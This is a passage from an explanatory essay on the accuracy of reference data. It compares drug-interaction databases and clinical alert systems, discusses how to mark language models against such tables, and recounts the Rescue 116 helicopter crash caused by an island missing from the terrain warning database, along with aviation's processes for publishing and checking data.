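Newer comparisons also find little overlap. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared Micromedex with the Thesaurus and the British National Formulary (BNF), counting pairs of ingredients instead of products. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through three online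 checkers. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) looked up six anticoagulants in three databases used in Switzerland.

| Comparison | Tables | Pairs | In one table only | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | First Databank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million | 79% | 5% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 78% | 6% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 70% | 9% |
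| *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* | Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 64% | 13% |

The tables differ partly because they cover different drugs. The BNF includes only medicines licensed in Britain and the Thesaurus only those licensed in France, while Micromedex covers about twice as many ingredients as either. When Kontsioti and colleagues limited the comparison to ingredients in all three tables, the share of pairs found in all three rose to 16%, but 56% were still in only one. They also compared editions from different dates, a BNF from June 2018 and a Thesaurus from September 2019.

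Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from editors using different thresholds, but suppliers also have a legal reason to list too many interactions. They might be sued if an unlisted interaction harms a patient, but not if a pointless warning annoys a doctor. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest this is one reason commercial tables are so large. Scheife and colleagues, whose group included employees of several suppliers, also describe the incentive.

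Even when the tables list the same pair, they often rate its severity differently. Of the 107 pairs that Shareef and colleagues found in all three checkers, only 39 had the same severity rating in each. For the anticoagulant apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac, Micromedex gave "major", Drugs.com "moderate" and Lexicomp "minor". In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2022), the reference work Stockley's rated 37.4% of its interactions as severe, compared with 0.9% for MediQ.

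The suppliers agree much more about the most dangerous pairs. Fung and colleagues checked the three commercial tables against an ONC list of highly significant interactions, and each table covered at least 99.8% of the alerts the list would have raised. There are still gaps. When Kontsioti and colleagues collected their data, Micromedex had no entry for the antifungal voriconazole with tadalafil, an erectile dysfunction drug, although voriconazole increases the body's exposure to tadalafil. None of these comparisons gives an error rate. Estimating one would require checking a sample of rows against the original evidence.

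### 38,409 alerts at a Belgian hospital

University Hospitals Leuven, a Belgian teaching hospital with 1,995 beds, had already narrowed down its supplier's table. A group of the hospital's doctors and pharmacists reviews the three most serious of the supplier's eight categories of interaction and grades each drug pair in them as "very severe", "severe" or "other". If a doctor prescribes a very severe pair, the software requires a typed reason and a password before the order can go ahead.

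Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) examined two years of drug-interaction alerts in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Just 64 kinds of drug pair produced 38,409 alerts, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them.

Half of the alerts were for two anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. But the software looked for interacting drugs prescribed up to seven days before or after the new one, whether or not the patient would take both at once, so it flagged a switch from one anticoagulant to another as a dangerous combination. Doctors overrode 92.2% of these alerts, usually explaining that the treatments did not overlap.

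Another 32% of the alerts were for pairs of drugs that both lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing. A long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The software did not use the patient's own measurements, so it raised the alert even if the interval was normal or staff were already monitoring it. In both groups, the table correctly listed the drugs as interacting. The false alarms came from how the software applied the table, so a more accurate table would not have prevented them.

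Hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and sent the doctor a recommendation in 453 cases (3.2%). Among the reviewed overrides of the alert about prescribing two anticoagulants together, 88 involved patients who were due to receive both drugs, and the doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88. Deleting this unpopular alert would have removed the warning in those cases, although the alert alone had not been enough, since the doctors had overridden it.

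Doctors' opinions did little to help the hospital choose which alerts to remove. Only about one in ten doctors answered a survey, and of the 173 who gave usable replies, 56 named the anticoagulant alert as the least useful and 53 named it as the most useful.

### An emergency department that changed supplier

In May 2019 Samsung Medical Center in Seoul replaced Medi-Span with a cheaper Korean table, KIMS POC. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, followed the effect on 829,474 prescription orders in its emergency department. The new table received updates every week instead of every month, but its overall coverage was much smaller:

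| | Medi-Span | KIMS POC |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Monthly | Weekly |
| Entries, all types of alert | 113,340 | 42,656 |
| Entries for drug interactions | 3,605 | 6,282 |
| Orders that raised an alert | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Alerts that doctors overrode | 60.8% | 67.4% |

The smaller table raised slightly more alerts overall, but the changes for individual drugs were much larger. The share of orders for the painkiller ketorolac that raised an alert fell from 62%, mostly about the dose, to 8%. One form of sodium bicarbonate went from almost no alerts to alerts on 58% of orders. KIMS POC also had no warnings about duplicate drugs or drugs unsuited to a patient's illness, and more frequent updates could not make up for that.

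Jung and colleagues' figures show that doctors in the same department can get very different warnings about the same drug after a purchasing decision. The figures don't show which table was safer, because the study did not assess whether the alerts were correct or whether patients came to harm. A hospital planning to change tables could run both on a month of past orders and have a pharmacist examine the drugs whose alerts differ most.

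### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, runs the yearly test that ONC's guide mentions. Almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024. A hospital receives 10 to 14 fictitious patients, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, and enters them in its live records system. A prescriber then places a set of dangerous orders for them and writes down any warning that appears. The designers based the orders on real cases in which patients suffered serious harm or died, according to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*. Each hospital gets a slightly different set, to discourage cheating. The score is a simple fraction:

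score = orders that raised the correct warning ÷ test orders that the system allowed the prescriber to place

This is a known-answer test of the table, the hospital's settings and the ordering software together. To test the table separately, Co and colleagues ran a test that one hospital had received in 2018 on Medi-Span as supplied, with every alert switched on. Medi-Span scored 94%, whereas hospitals that used it averaged 65.7% that year, with individual scores from 24% to 100%. On drug interactions, Medi-Span scored 100% and the hospitals 78%. On drugs that were dangerous given a patient's diagnosis, Medi-Span again scored 100% and the hospitals 36%.

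The hospitals did better than the supplier at catching orders with a dangerous route, such as an injection into the wrong part of the body. They caught 95% of these orders, while Medi-Span caught half. Medi-Span's editors had considered some of these situations too unlikely to include, but the supplier is now adding them. Many hospitals also make such orders impossible. For instance, some let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, because injecting it into the spinal fluid is dangerous.

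Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span, and the result favors its product. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a hospital that turned on every alert to reach 94% might overwhelm its doctors. But the table can't easily explain the wide range of scores among hospitals, since they all had the same one. The brand of records system accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

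More recent results show the same spread. Co and colleagues put recent national scores at about 75%. They also report preliminary findings from the 2024 test, in which scores ranged from 69% to 93% in one group of 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16. Within each group, all the hospitals had the same records system and the same supplier's table.

### Marking a language model's answers

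When a researcher tests a language model on drug interactions and uses an interaction table as the answer key, the score will depend heavily on which table they pick. Suppose a model had memorised the BNF perfectly and the researcher marked it against the Thesaurus. Based on the overlap that Kontsioti and colleagues measured, the model would miss 62% of the interactions in the Thesaurus, and 72% of the interactions it named would count as false alarms. If the researcher asked only about ingredients found in all three tables in that study, the figures would still be 29% and 57%.

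A model can also get a high score with little ability to identify interactions. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* (2024) compared Drugs.com with WebMD on 19,652 pairs and found that they agreed on 77%. In nine out of ten of those agreements, neither site listed an interaction. Of the roughly 5,900 pairs that at least one site did list, the two gave the same grade to only 24%. A model that always answered "no interaction" would match either site at least about 70% of the time. Researchers should therefore report missed interactions and false alarms separately.

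The grade for a drug pair can also change between editions. In 2019 the Thesaurus gave its lowest grade to the painkiller tramadol with the antidepressant paroxetine, a pair that the BNF rated severe. The 2020 edition raised the grade to "not recommended". A model that advised against the combination would have been wrong by the 2019 edition but right by the 2020 one.

One remedy is to use only pairs on which several tables agree. This leaves few pairs, mostly well-known ones, and the tables may agree because they share sources. *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* notes that Drugs.com takes information from both Multum and Micromedex, so an error in either could also appear in Drugs.com.

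A researcher can measure whether a model follows the table a hospital gives it, as Kousar and colleagues did with dosing facts. But a model that follows its table perfectly will repeat the table's omissions. Testing the model with cases of known harm, as Leapfrog does for ordering software, is a better way to find out whether patients are safe. Co and colleagues recommend a similar test for AI that helps with medication orders, at least once a year and perhaps more often, because small changes in a hospital's data can alter how the AI performs.

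### Every plausible pair or a short list

People who edit these tables disagree about how much to include. One editor interviewed by Romagnoli and colleagues wanted to list every interaction with credible evidence. Another specialist, who advised on alerts, wanted to list only those likely to have serious consequences.

One argument for a long list is that a short one would miss some patients at risk. Some dangerous interactions will probably never appear in a clinical study, and a Swedish and Finnish table has a separate evidence grade for them. A short list also risks leaving out more alerts that should appear, and users seldom report these omissions.

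Supporters of a short list reply that a long one causes alert fatigue. Merative gives this as its reason for leaving out interactions with weak evidence or little clinical effect. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content* describes two short lists that ONC has sponsored. One contains high-priority drug pairs that should produce an alert in any care setting, and the other contains pairs whose alerts do not need to interrupt anyone.

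The Leuven results support limiting interruptions to a short list of pairs, since even 64 carefully chosen kinds of pair produced mostly unnecessary alerts, but they do not support removing other pairs from the table. The hospital shows its less serious interactions in a bar on the screen, where doctors can look them up without having to respond. This arrangement seems better, provided that somebody reviews which pairs trigger interruptions. An AI guardrail could work similarly. Instead of blocking every answer that matches a row, it could block only the few combinations that nearly all references list as dangerous, and show the others to the nurse with their severity, evidence and date of last review.

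## The island missing from Rescue 116's warning system

On 14 March 2017 an Irish Coast Guard helicopter struck an island that was missing from the stored map in its ground-proximity warning system. All four people on board died: the commander Dara Fitzpatrick, the co-pilot Mark Duffy, the winch operator Paul Ormsby and the winchman Ciarán Smith. Pilots at CHC Ireland, which operated the helicopter, had noticed the omission nearly four years earlier.

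Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) describes the flight in its final report, *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland 14 March 2017* (2021). The helicopter, call sign Rescue 116, left Dublin shortly after 11 p.m. to support another rescue helicopter, which was fetching an injured fisherman from a boat 140 nautical miles off the west coast. On the way, the crew decided to refuel at Blacksod, a landing site in County Mayo. It was dark, with mist, drizzle and cloud at 300 to 400 feet.

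The crew chose a route to Blacksod that CHC had programmed into the helicopter's navigation computer. Its first waypoint, BLKMO, was almost at the same place as Black Rock, an island with a lighthouse nine nautical miles west of Blacksod. They flew out over the sea, descended to 200 feet and turned back towards BLKMO. At 00:46 the helicopter hit the western end of Black Rock, which the AAIU describes as a 282-foot obstacle, and fell into the sea.

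### Live sensors and stored terrain

The warning system was Honeywell's Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS), which has two sets of functions. One set, the basic modes, relies on live measurements such as airspeed and landing gear position, without using a map. The most important instrument for these modes is the radar altimeter, which measures the helicopter's height above the surface.

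The look-ahead modes use two reference tables, a terrain database and a database of man-made obstacles. The system predicts the helicopter's path from its position and altitude, which come partly from GPS, and compares that path with the stored terrain and obstacles. If the path conflicts with either, the system turns on warning lights and gives a spoken alert. It can also draw the stored terrain around the helicopter on a cockpit screen.

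The island was missing from the terrain database and the lighthouse from the obstacle database, so the look-ahead modes could not warn of either. Even if both had been included, the spoken alert might have come late. The crew had selected a low-altitude setting that shortens the look-ahead distance from 1.1 to 0.75 nautical miles at 120 knots. Below 100 knots the system shortens it further, and at 70 knots or less it gives no look-ahead warnings at all. The helicopter's airspeed was about 77 knots. The crew checked the screen twice in the last minutes, so complete databases would probably have helped them more through the picture on the screen than through the spoken alert.

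### Why the basic modes gave no useful warning

The basic modes did not need the missing data, but most of them were of no use in slow, level flight over the sea. The S-92A does not use the mode for rapid descent. Another mode applies after take-off, and a third applies on a radio-guided approach to a runway. The mode for fast-approaching terrain uses the radar altimeter and the vertical speed, and the low-altitude setting had made it much less sensitive. In any case, the radar height over flat water hardly changes until the helicopter reaches the cliff.

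Another mode warns when a helicopter is too close to the ground. The system uses lowered landing gear as a sign that the crew intends to land. The crew had lowered the gear, so at 80 knots the threshold for this warning was 10 feet instead of 150 feet. The higher threshold would probably have made little difference, since the recorded radar height was still above 200 feet about two seconds before the impact.

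One basic alert did sound in time. At 00:45:40, 28 seconds before the impact, an automatic voice called "altitude, altitude". Honeywell later ran the recorded flight data through a simulation and found that the alert sounded because the helicopter's radar height had dropped to about 170 feet, below the 180-foot minimum the crew had set. The helicopter was then passing over Carrickduff and Carrickad, two low rocks about 0.65 nautical miles west of Black Rock.

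Fitzpatrick explained the alert as "just a small little island that's B L M O itself". She seems to have thought the low rocks were the only land near the waypoint, and nothing on the terrain display showed otherwise. The same alert sounded again as the helicopter hit Black Rock.

### Where the omission came from

Honeywell said in a statement printed by AIN (2017), an aviation news service, that its terrain data came from a digitised topographic map that did not include Black Rock. The obstacle data, from an outside supplier, had nothing on the island either. Installing each new edition of the database on time would not have helped, because the island was missing from the source data.

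Honeywell also looked at two other sets of terrain data: SRTM, from a space shuttle's radar, and ASTER, from a satellite instrument. Both included Black Rock but showed it as considerably lower than it is. Copying the island from either would have added it at the wrong height. If the stored height had been 150 feet, for example, a crew at 200 feet might have thought they would clear it. But the screen would have shown land at BLKMO, and a crew that expected open water might have investigated. Comparing the data sets before the accident would also have revealed that one was missing an island, although somebody would still have had to establish its true height.

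The lighthouse may have been too short for the system's obstacle database. According to the helicopter's flight manual, that database covers known man-made obstacles more than 100 feet high. FlightGlobal reports a similar minimum of 30 metres from the European aviation safety agency, EASA, and gives the lighthouse's own height as 50 feet. If the supplier measured structures from their base, the lighthouse did not qualify, even though its top was far above a helicopter at 200 feet. The system could then warn a crew only if its terrain table contained the rock underneath.

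At the 2022 inquest, the AAIU's chief investigator, Jurgen Whyte, gave a different threshold. According to Flight Safety Australia's *The phantom menace*, he said Black Rock would not have qualified for the system's map because it was less than 100 metres high. If so, the rules for the table excluded it, and a complaint about this one island could have failed even if it had reached the right person.

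### Two more maps without the island

The helicopter's other maps also had gaps at Black Rock. One was a moving map that the pilots could display in the cockpit. CHC's supplier could not get the Irish charts in digital form, so it had scanned them. When AAIU investigators flew in another CHC helicopter, they found that the scanned chart ended before Black Rock and that the waypoint BLKMO appeared on a blank white margin.

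The other was on a laptop at the winchman's station. It held images from Ordnance Survey Ireland, the state mapping agency, which showed plain blue at Black Rock. The blue looked like open water but marked an area the map didn't cover. The agency told the AAIU that it had supplied this map series in response to a request about inland and mountainous areas, and that the mapped detail ended about four kilometres east of the island.

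CHC had tested these images in December 2012. Its staff checked that points on the grid were in the right place, compared outlines and features with other charts, and confirmed in flight that the helicopter's position appeared correctly. The tests were meant to show whether the maps lined up with CHC's waypoints, so a map could pass them with an island missing. CHC told the AAIU that it had not thought it necessary to check the contents systematically, because the data came from the official mapping agency.

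A known-answer test for missing land would have taken little work. CHC's route guide had only 29 routes, and three of them began close to a high obstacle. Someone could have looked up the start of each route on every map and in the warning system, then compared the results with the heights printed in the guide.

### The emails of June 2013

Missed alerts usually go unreported because nobody sees them, but a pilot who can see a lighthouse that is absent from the screen has direct evidence of an omission. This happened on the route that Rescue 116 later used. RTÉ's *Pilot raised Blackrock issues four years before crash*, by Ireland's public broadcaster, sets out the correspondence from the AAIU's report:

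- On 26 June 2013 a pilot emailed several colleagues that a crew had flown the route the night before and that the Black Rock lighthouse did not appear on the EGPWS. The pilot called it an "obvious hazard" and added that the other programmed route to Blacksod had the same problem.
- On 27 June another pilot wrote that Inishmurray and a different Black Rock, in Sligo Bay, were missing too.
- On 28 June a pilot told Honeywell that "a few islands and lighthouses locally" were not in the database. Honeywell asked for details the same day.
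- On 2 July the pilot sent further details, and Honeywell replied that it had opened a problem report.
- In March 2015 Honeywell closed the problem report without changing the database.

When the AAIU asked, Honeywell reviewed its files and found no record that the group concerned had received "specific actionable data on what islands and lighthouses to add". This is hard to reconcile with the email of 2 July. The details may have been too vague to use, or may have reached the person who answered the pilot but not the people who edited the database. Two islands on that stretch of coast are called Black Rock, so a name alone would not have been enough. An editor would have needed coordinates and a height from a reliable survey. But the problem report was open for about 20 months, easily long enough to ask the pilot again.

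CHC did not pursue the matter either. The pilot who wrote to Honeywell had copied in eight colleagues, and the AAIU found no evidence that any of them later asked about the outcome. CHC told investigators that the pilots should have used its formal safety-reporting system, and that management had not known about the discussion. The AAIU found that some staff were reluctant to file formal reports for fear of criticism, and that some preferred to settle problems informally. The email did not make anyone responsible for following up. A July 2013 proposal to record which routes crews had test-flown, and to update the guide accordingly, was also not assigned to anyone.

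CHC could have protected its crews without waiting for Honeywell. According to Flight Safety Australia, the route notes already mentioned the lighthouse, and the first pilot suggested in the original email that they also highlight its absence from the EGPWS. With that one line added, every later crew would have known not to rely on a clear screen at BLKMO.

The AAIU offers a reason why an error on this route could last so long. Aircraft from many operators use the approaches to a large airport every day, so several operators and the airport itself are likely to notice and report a fault in the stored terrain. CHC was the only operator that used its route guide, and nobody recorded how often crews flew each route. CHC's pilots did discover the omission, but the lack of other users helps to explain why the complaint carried little weight. At a busy airport, if one company had mishandled a report,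 another operator or the airport would probably have made one too.

### A display without obstacles

As the helicopter descended through about 800 feet, Fitzpatrick asked Duffy to confirm that they were clear ahead on the radar and the EGPWS. He said they were, on the ten-mile range. During the turn back towards BLKMO, Smith announced that they were clear to the left, and about 30 seconds later Duffy again reported a clear path on both instruments. Each report described the displays accurately, but the crew mistakenly treated a screen that showed no obstacles as evidence that there were none.

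The radar display also failed to show the island, for an unrelated reason, so it seemed to confirm the EGPWS independently. The radar was a live sensor and could detect an island missing from the stored map. But it was in a mode that displays the strongest echoes from land in magenta, and the navigation display used the same colour for the waypoint marker and the line leading to it. AIN's *Bad Night At Black Rock* (2022) reports the AAIU's conclusion that the marker and line had probably hidden Black Rock.

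| Source of information | At Black Rock |
|---|---|
| EGPWS terrain and obstacle data | No island and no lighthouse |
| Cockpit moving map | Blank margin beyond the edge of the chart |
| Detailed map on the winchman's laptop | Open water |
| Radar | Echo probably hidden by the waypoint marker and route line |
| Printed route guide | A red dot, the number 282 and the name Blackrock |
| Infrared camera | The island, seen about 600 metres away |

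Smith saw the island on the infrared camera about 12 seconds before impact and told Fitzpatrick to come right. Fitzpatrick asked him to confirm the turn, he answered "twenty degrees right", and she told Duffy to select the autopilot's heading mode. They followed the normal procedure for a change of course until Smith shouted at them to turn. Flight Safety Australia argues that the earlier checks had given the crew a mental picture of their surroundings that was hard to abandon, even with Black Rock on the camera.

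The AAIU's report discusses automation bias, the tendency to favour information from automated systems over other sources, such as a paper chart. The two pilots were tired, having been awake for about 17 and 18 hours by AIN's account, but their reliance on automation also reflected company practice. CHC instructed crews in its operations manual to make maximum use of automation, and Flight Safety Australia describes checking the EGPWS for a clear path as standard practice at the company.

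Six days earlier, a different crew had planned to use the same route. One of them, who had once worked at the Sligo base, mentioned a large rock on it, so they decided to fly it at 900 feet. The weather turned out to be good enough for them to go straight to Blacksod instead. Ormsby was on both flights. On the first, he had seen Black Rock on the camera screen, but the winchman who showed it to him doubted that it had made much of an impression. On the night of the accident, Fitzpatrick said she had not been to Blacksod in about 15 years.

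### The manuals and the planned route

Some pilots think it unfair to blame the warning system. In The Irish Times' *Rescue 116 report is exceptionally thorough, pilots say*, one describes the EGPWS as a last resort for preventing crashes, not a tool for routine navigation. The helicopter's flight manual and Honeywell's own manual support this view, as both prohibit using the EGPWS for navigation. According to the flight manual, the obstacle database is incomplete and has no coverage in some parts of the world. Honeywell's manual also prohibits the low-altitude setting during instrument flight, except on approaches to offshore platforms, although CHC's manual allowed the setting for search and rescue.

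These warnings are a fair defence of Honeywell, but they did little to help the crew. The flight manual also describes the terrain display as an awareness tool, and CHC's normal screen layouts included it as an option for both pilots. A crew cannot tell from a general warning which obstacles are missing, and a missing island looks the same as open sea on the screen.

The route was arguably the more serious fault. BLKMO was in the water just off the island's eastern end, so a helicopter flying straight to it from the west had to cross Black Rock. Both pilots had reviewed the route without noticing the island. According to the AAIU, each probably believed that the route's design would keep them clear of terrain if they followed it (Parsons, 2021, *Pilots complained of obstacles years before fatal Irish Coast Guard S-92 crash*). The guide included the island's height, but only in small print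 on a page that was hard to read in the S-92A's poor cockpit lighting.

The AAIU concluded that the probable cause was the helicopter manoeuvring at 200 feet, at night and in poor weather, while its crew did not know about a 282-foot obstacle on the way to the route's first waypoint. Its report also lists 12 contributory causes, including the crew's inability to judge visibility accurately over the Atlantic at night, under cloud and at that height. Problems with the navigation systems also contributed, according to The Irish Times' *Concerns raised about warning system years before Rescue 116 crash*. The pilots' association IALPA, in *Rescue 116 Crew Tragically Failed by Irish Regulation*, called the crew's performance exemplary and blamed the regulators.

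Nobody can be certain that a complete terrain table would have saved the helicopter. But the crew asked the right question twice and acted on the answer, so they would have had a good chance if their screen had shown the island. A safer route, or a rule to stay higher until past Black Rock, would have protected them even with the incomplete table.

### What changed after the accident

A month after the accident, the AAIU's preliminary report made a recommendation to CHC about its route guides. The final report made 42 recommendations, including 19 to CHC, 15 to the transport minister and five to the Irish Aviation Authority. It recommended that CHC review its guidance, procedures and training for the EGPWS, as David Young of the PA news agency reported, and make crews aware of automation bias. The transport department and CHC committed to the reforms. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Aviation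 Regulator Statement Regarding R116 AAIU Report* (2021) accepted the recommendations addressed to the regulator and stated that they were already in place or on the way.

EASA was more cautious at first. In 2017 it told FlightGlobal that it considered existing terrain-warning systems adequate but was discussing possible improvements with manufacturers and national regulators. It acknowledged that designers had adapted the helicopter versions from systems for aeroplanes, which have very different requirements.

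The official height of Black Rock also changed after the accident. The Irish Aviation Authority asked Ordnance Survey Ireland to confirm the heights of the island and its lighthouse, and aeronautical charts published in May 2019 give 262 feet instead of 282. Even the sources that included the island apparently had its height wrong, although the old figure was too high, which is safer than too low.

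CHC now has a procedure for recording which version of each map its staff load. According to the AAIU's final report, the procedure does not cover checking the maps' contents, which CHC still leaves to the state agency that supplies them. CHC added that crews can report any errors they find, as they could before.

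## How aviation publishes, checks and withdraws its data

Data about a new radio mast passes through several organisations before a cockpit warning system can use it. A surveyor measures the mast's position and height and reports them to the country's aeronautical information service, which adds them to the Aeronautical Information Publication (AIP), the country's official reference on its airports, routes and obstacles. Data suppliers such as Jeppesen, Lufthansa Systems and NAVBLUE collect these publications from many countries and convert them into a common format. Equipment makers such as Honeywell and Universal Avionics turn the result into files for their own systems, and each aircraft's operator loads the files.

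Each organisation relies mostly on the one before it. If the surveyor's report never arrives, or the source map lacks an island, as it did for Rescue 116, the crew will get no warning even if every later organisation does its work perfectly.

### Changes on the same day everywhere

Moving a waypoint causes a different problem, because the pilot and the controller may have different positions for it for a while. To avoid this, states make such changes on shared dates. ICAO's *Aeronautical Information Updates* (2018), a chapter of the United Nations aviation agency's rules for states, sets these dates 28 days apart. States must use them for significant changes to air routes, airspace boundaries and similar information. The system, known as AIRAC, works only if everyone follows it because, as ICAO explains, the information must be the same for pilots, dispatchers and controllers, and in onboard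 computers and charts.

A change has to reach its users at least 28 days before it takes effect, according to Liegeois (2018), in *AIRAC Adherence*, a presentation for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. Universal Avionics' *Avionics Database Release Schedule* promises customers the new navigation file 14 days before that date. For the first cycle of 2026, the timetable was:

| Date | Step |
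|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Last day for the state's change to reach its users |
| 8 January 2026 | Universal Avionics releases the new file |
| 22 January 2026 | The change takes effect |

The suppliers therefore have about two weeks to process the changes, and operators have another two to load them. Obstacle data often takes longer to update. The obstacle releases that Universal Avionics lists for 2025 are 12 weeks apart, so a mast that just misses one release may not appear in the data for almost three months.

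National publications also need a consistent form so that suppliers can combine them reliably. The *EUROCONTROL Guidelines for harmonised AIP publication and data set provision* (Wojtowicz, Petrovsky and Coric, latest edition December 2025) cover this for European states.

### Permitted error rates and checksums

ICAO sorts aeronautical data into three integrity classes, according to how likely a corrupted value is to cause a catastrophe. Each class has traditionally had a maximum error rate:

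| Class | Risk of catastrophe from corrupted data | Permitted error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 | A tall mast far from any airport |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 | A waypoint on an air route |
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million | The position of a runway's threshold |

Integrity here means that a value has not been lost or altered since its origin. The rates therefore limit corruption on the way to the aircraft, such as a damaged file or a copying error, but not the surveyor's own mistakes.

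Organisations detect corruption mainly with checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from the data and sent with it. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the results. For example, the information service could divide the height of the mast by 97 and send the remainder. For 1,085 feet the remainder is 18. If somebody swaps two digits and the height becomes 1,805, the remainder is 59, and the recipient knows something has changed.

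This toy checksum would miss about one random change in 97. For example, a height of 1,182 feet also leaves a remainder of 18. Aviation uses a stronger relative of this method, the cyclic redundancy code, which treats the whole file as a long string of binary digits and keeps a much longer remainder. With a remainder of 32 binary digits, a random change has roughly one chance in 4.3 billion of going undetected. Latvia's air navigation service, LGS, offers a public tool for one such code, CRC32Q, on its *Data validation tool* page.

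Not all corruption is random, and some codes catch particular patterns of damage better than others. *AC 00-66*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that designers have very little information on how well a given code will work in their own equipment.

No checksum can detect a value that was wrong when somebody entered it. If the surveyor's office types 1,805 instead of 1,085 and then calculates the remainder, it will get 59. Every later recipient will also get 59, so the wrong height will pass every checksum test on its way to the aircraft. The checksum will also match if the office left the mast out of the file. To find such errors, someone has to compare the data with an independent source, such as a second survey or a satellite image.

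### What a letter of acceptance covers

Suppliers interpret, convert and select data as well as transfer files, and they have to control all of these steps. The main standard for this work is DO-200B, from the American standards body RTCA. It requires an organisation to define the quality its data must have, check the data it receives and control each step of its processing. The FAA's *AC 20-153B* (2016) explains how an organisation can show that it meets the standard and receive a letter of acceptance.

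Of the two types of letter, Type 1 covers data prepared to agreed requirements but not tied to particular equipment, as Jeppesen explains to its customers. Type 2 covers data for named avionics systems, such as those in Universal Avionics' *FAA AC 20-153A Type 2 LOA Status*. Suppliers with Type 1 approval must tell users about any data they have altered, according to Universal Avionics' *Lufthansa Systems*, a page of navigation data notices.

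A letter of acceptance is evidence that a supplier's process is sound, but it does not certify that each mast is in the right place. The FAA's circular excludes the states that publish the source data, which are governed by ICAO's rules and their own laws. A supplier could therefore comply fully with DO-200B and still deliver the surveyor's figure of 1,805 feet to thousands of aircraft.

Suppliers do catch some of the states' mistakes. NAVBLUE's *Omitted Notification Bulletin* (2026) lists data that the company left out of the August 2026 cycle while it waited for governments to answer questions:

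- An approach to Iwakuni in Japan was missing because nine of its waypoints had no published coordinates.
- An approach in Canada had a checksum problem. An internal note records that the checksum failed in one program but worked on EUROCONTROL's website.
- At a Dutch military airfield, the state had renamed runway 07 as 07R, but the data block for the approach still had the old name. NAVBLUE removed the parts of the approach that depended on it.
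- Two new approaches at a Dallas airport used identifiers that already belonged to other approaches there. NAVBLUE included them without the minimums for the most precise type of GPS approach.

NAVBLUE would rather omit an entry than publish one that may be wrong. This is sensible for an approach, because a pilot who cannot find it in the computer will notice and choose another. It would be a poor policy for masts and mountains, because a pilot could mistake a missing one for clear air. Queries can also stay open for a long time. In the bulletin, one about a set of Turkish departure routes appears to have been open since an amendment of December 2023.

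### Errors the suppliers already know about

Suppliers also publish lists of errors found after release. Between 8 June and 2 September 2026, Universal Avionics' page listed nearly 50 notices about Lufthansa Systems data, including a few corrections and cancellations, and 24 about Jeppesen data. A supplier that looks harder will find more errors, so the difference doesn't show that Jeppesen's data was better. An older list, Collins Aerospace's *Database Alerts, Exclusions and Certifications*, includes alerts about the terrain data for Mont Blanc and Sugarloaf Mountain.

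The most useful notices explain what the crew will experience. Honeywell's *Runway Alerts* (2024) accompanied release 643 of the company's terrain database, which also contains runway data. Honeywell built the release from the data cycle that took effect on 31 October 2024 and issued it on 20 November, eight days before the next cycle began. By 16 December, Honeywell had listed nine airports where changes had made the release out of date or soon would.

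In Montreal, for example, one end of a runway had moved by 286 feet. A crew starting its take-off there might hear the warning "on taxiway", because the stored runway was too short. In the Chinese city of Xi'an, a runway was closing and a new one 603 metres to the north was taking over its name, 05L/23R. Honeywell's system would still use that name for the closed runway. The name is a reused identifier, like pelumide's old code in the hospital example.

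For each airport, the notice describes the likely false alarms and, where Honeywell had a date, the release that would remove them. It also advises operators to give pilots guidance, including to switch off terrain warnings "if warranted". A stale entry can therefore lead a crew to turn off a working checker close to the ground. Even so, it is safer for pilots to know which alert to expect at which runway than to learn to distrust all alerts.

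### Why aircraft fly with old data

A new database release protects an aircraft only once the operator has installed it. *Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS) Database Validity*, a risk assessment completed in August 2022 by IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that operators update terrain databases at varying intervals. They tend to follow the manufacturers' release dates rather than the risks on their own routes. One large European operator typically needed a month to update a single aircraft type across its fleet, while a smaller one aimed to do it within a week.

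Installing the update accounts for part of the delay. New types such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 can receive the file over a wireless network. On older aircraft, a mechanic has to update a memory card in the cockpit. Each new version counts as a new part, with its own work order, certification and release to service. On some Bombardier business jets, the operator sends the cards back to the manufacturer, according to Bombardier's *Collins releases Terrain Awareness & Warning System database update*. If such a jet has two units, both need the same version, or the pilots' screens may show different terrain.

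Operators with several aircraft types also have to follow several release schedules, and they usually cannot choose their terrain supplier. Some of the delay arises earlier, because states may publish changes late and often don't announce that an obstacle is gone. Until the database is updated, pilots depend on short notices called NOTAMs. IATA considers these a weak safeguard, because crews receive so many that they may miss an important one.

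According to the same risk assessment, crews learn to ignore the system after false alarms caused by old data, and some operators even instruct pilots to dismiss certain alerts. IATA's auditing standards recommended that airlines review their databases periodically but did not require it. The assessment discusses making the review compulsory. Operators objected to a fixed 28-day rule, and IATA favoured letting each airline set an interval according to its risks.

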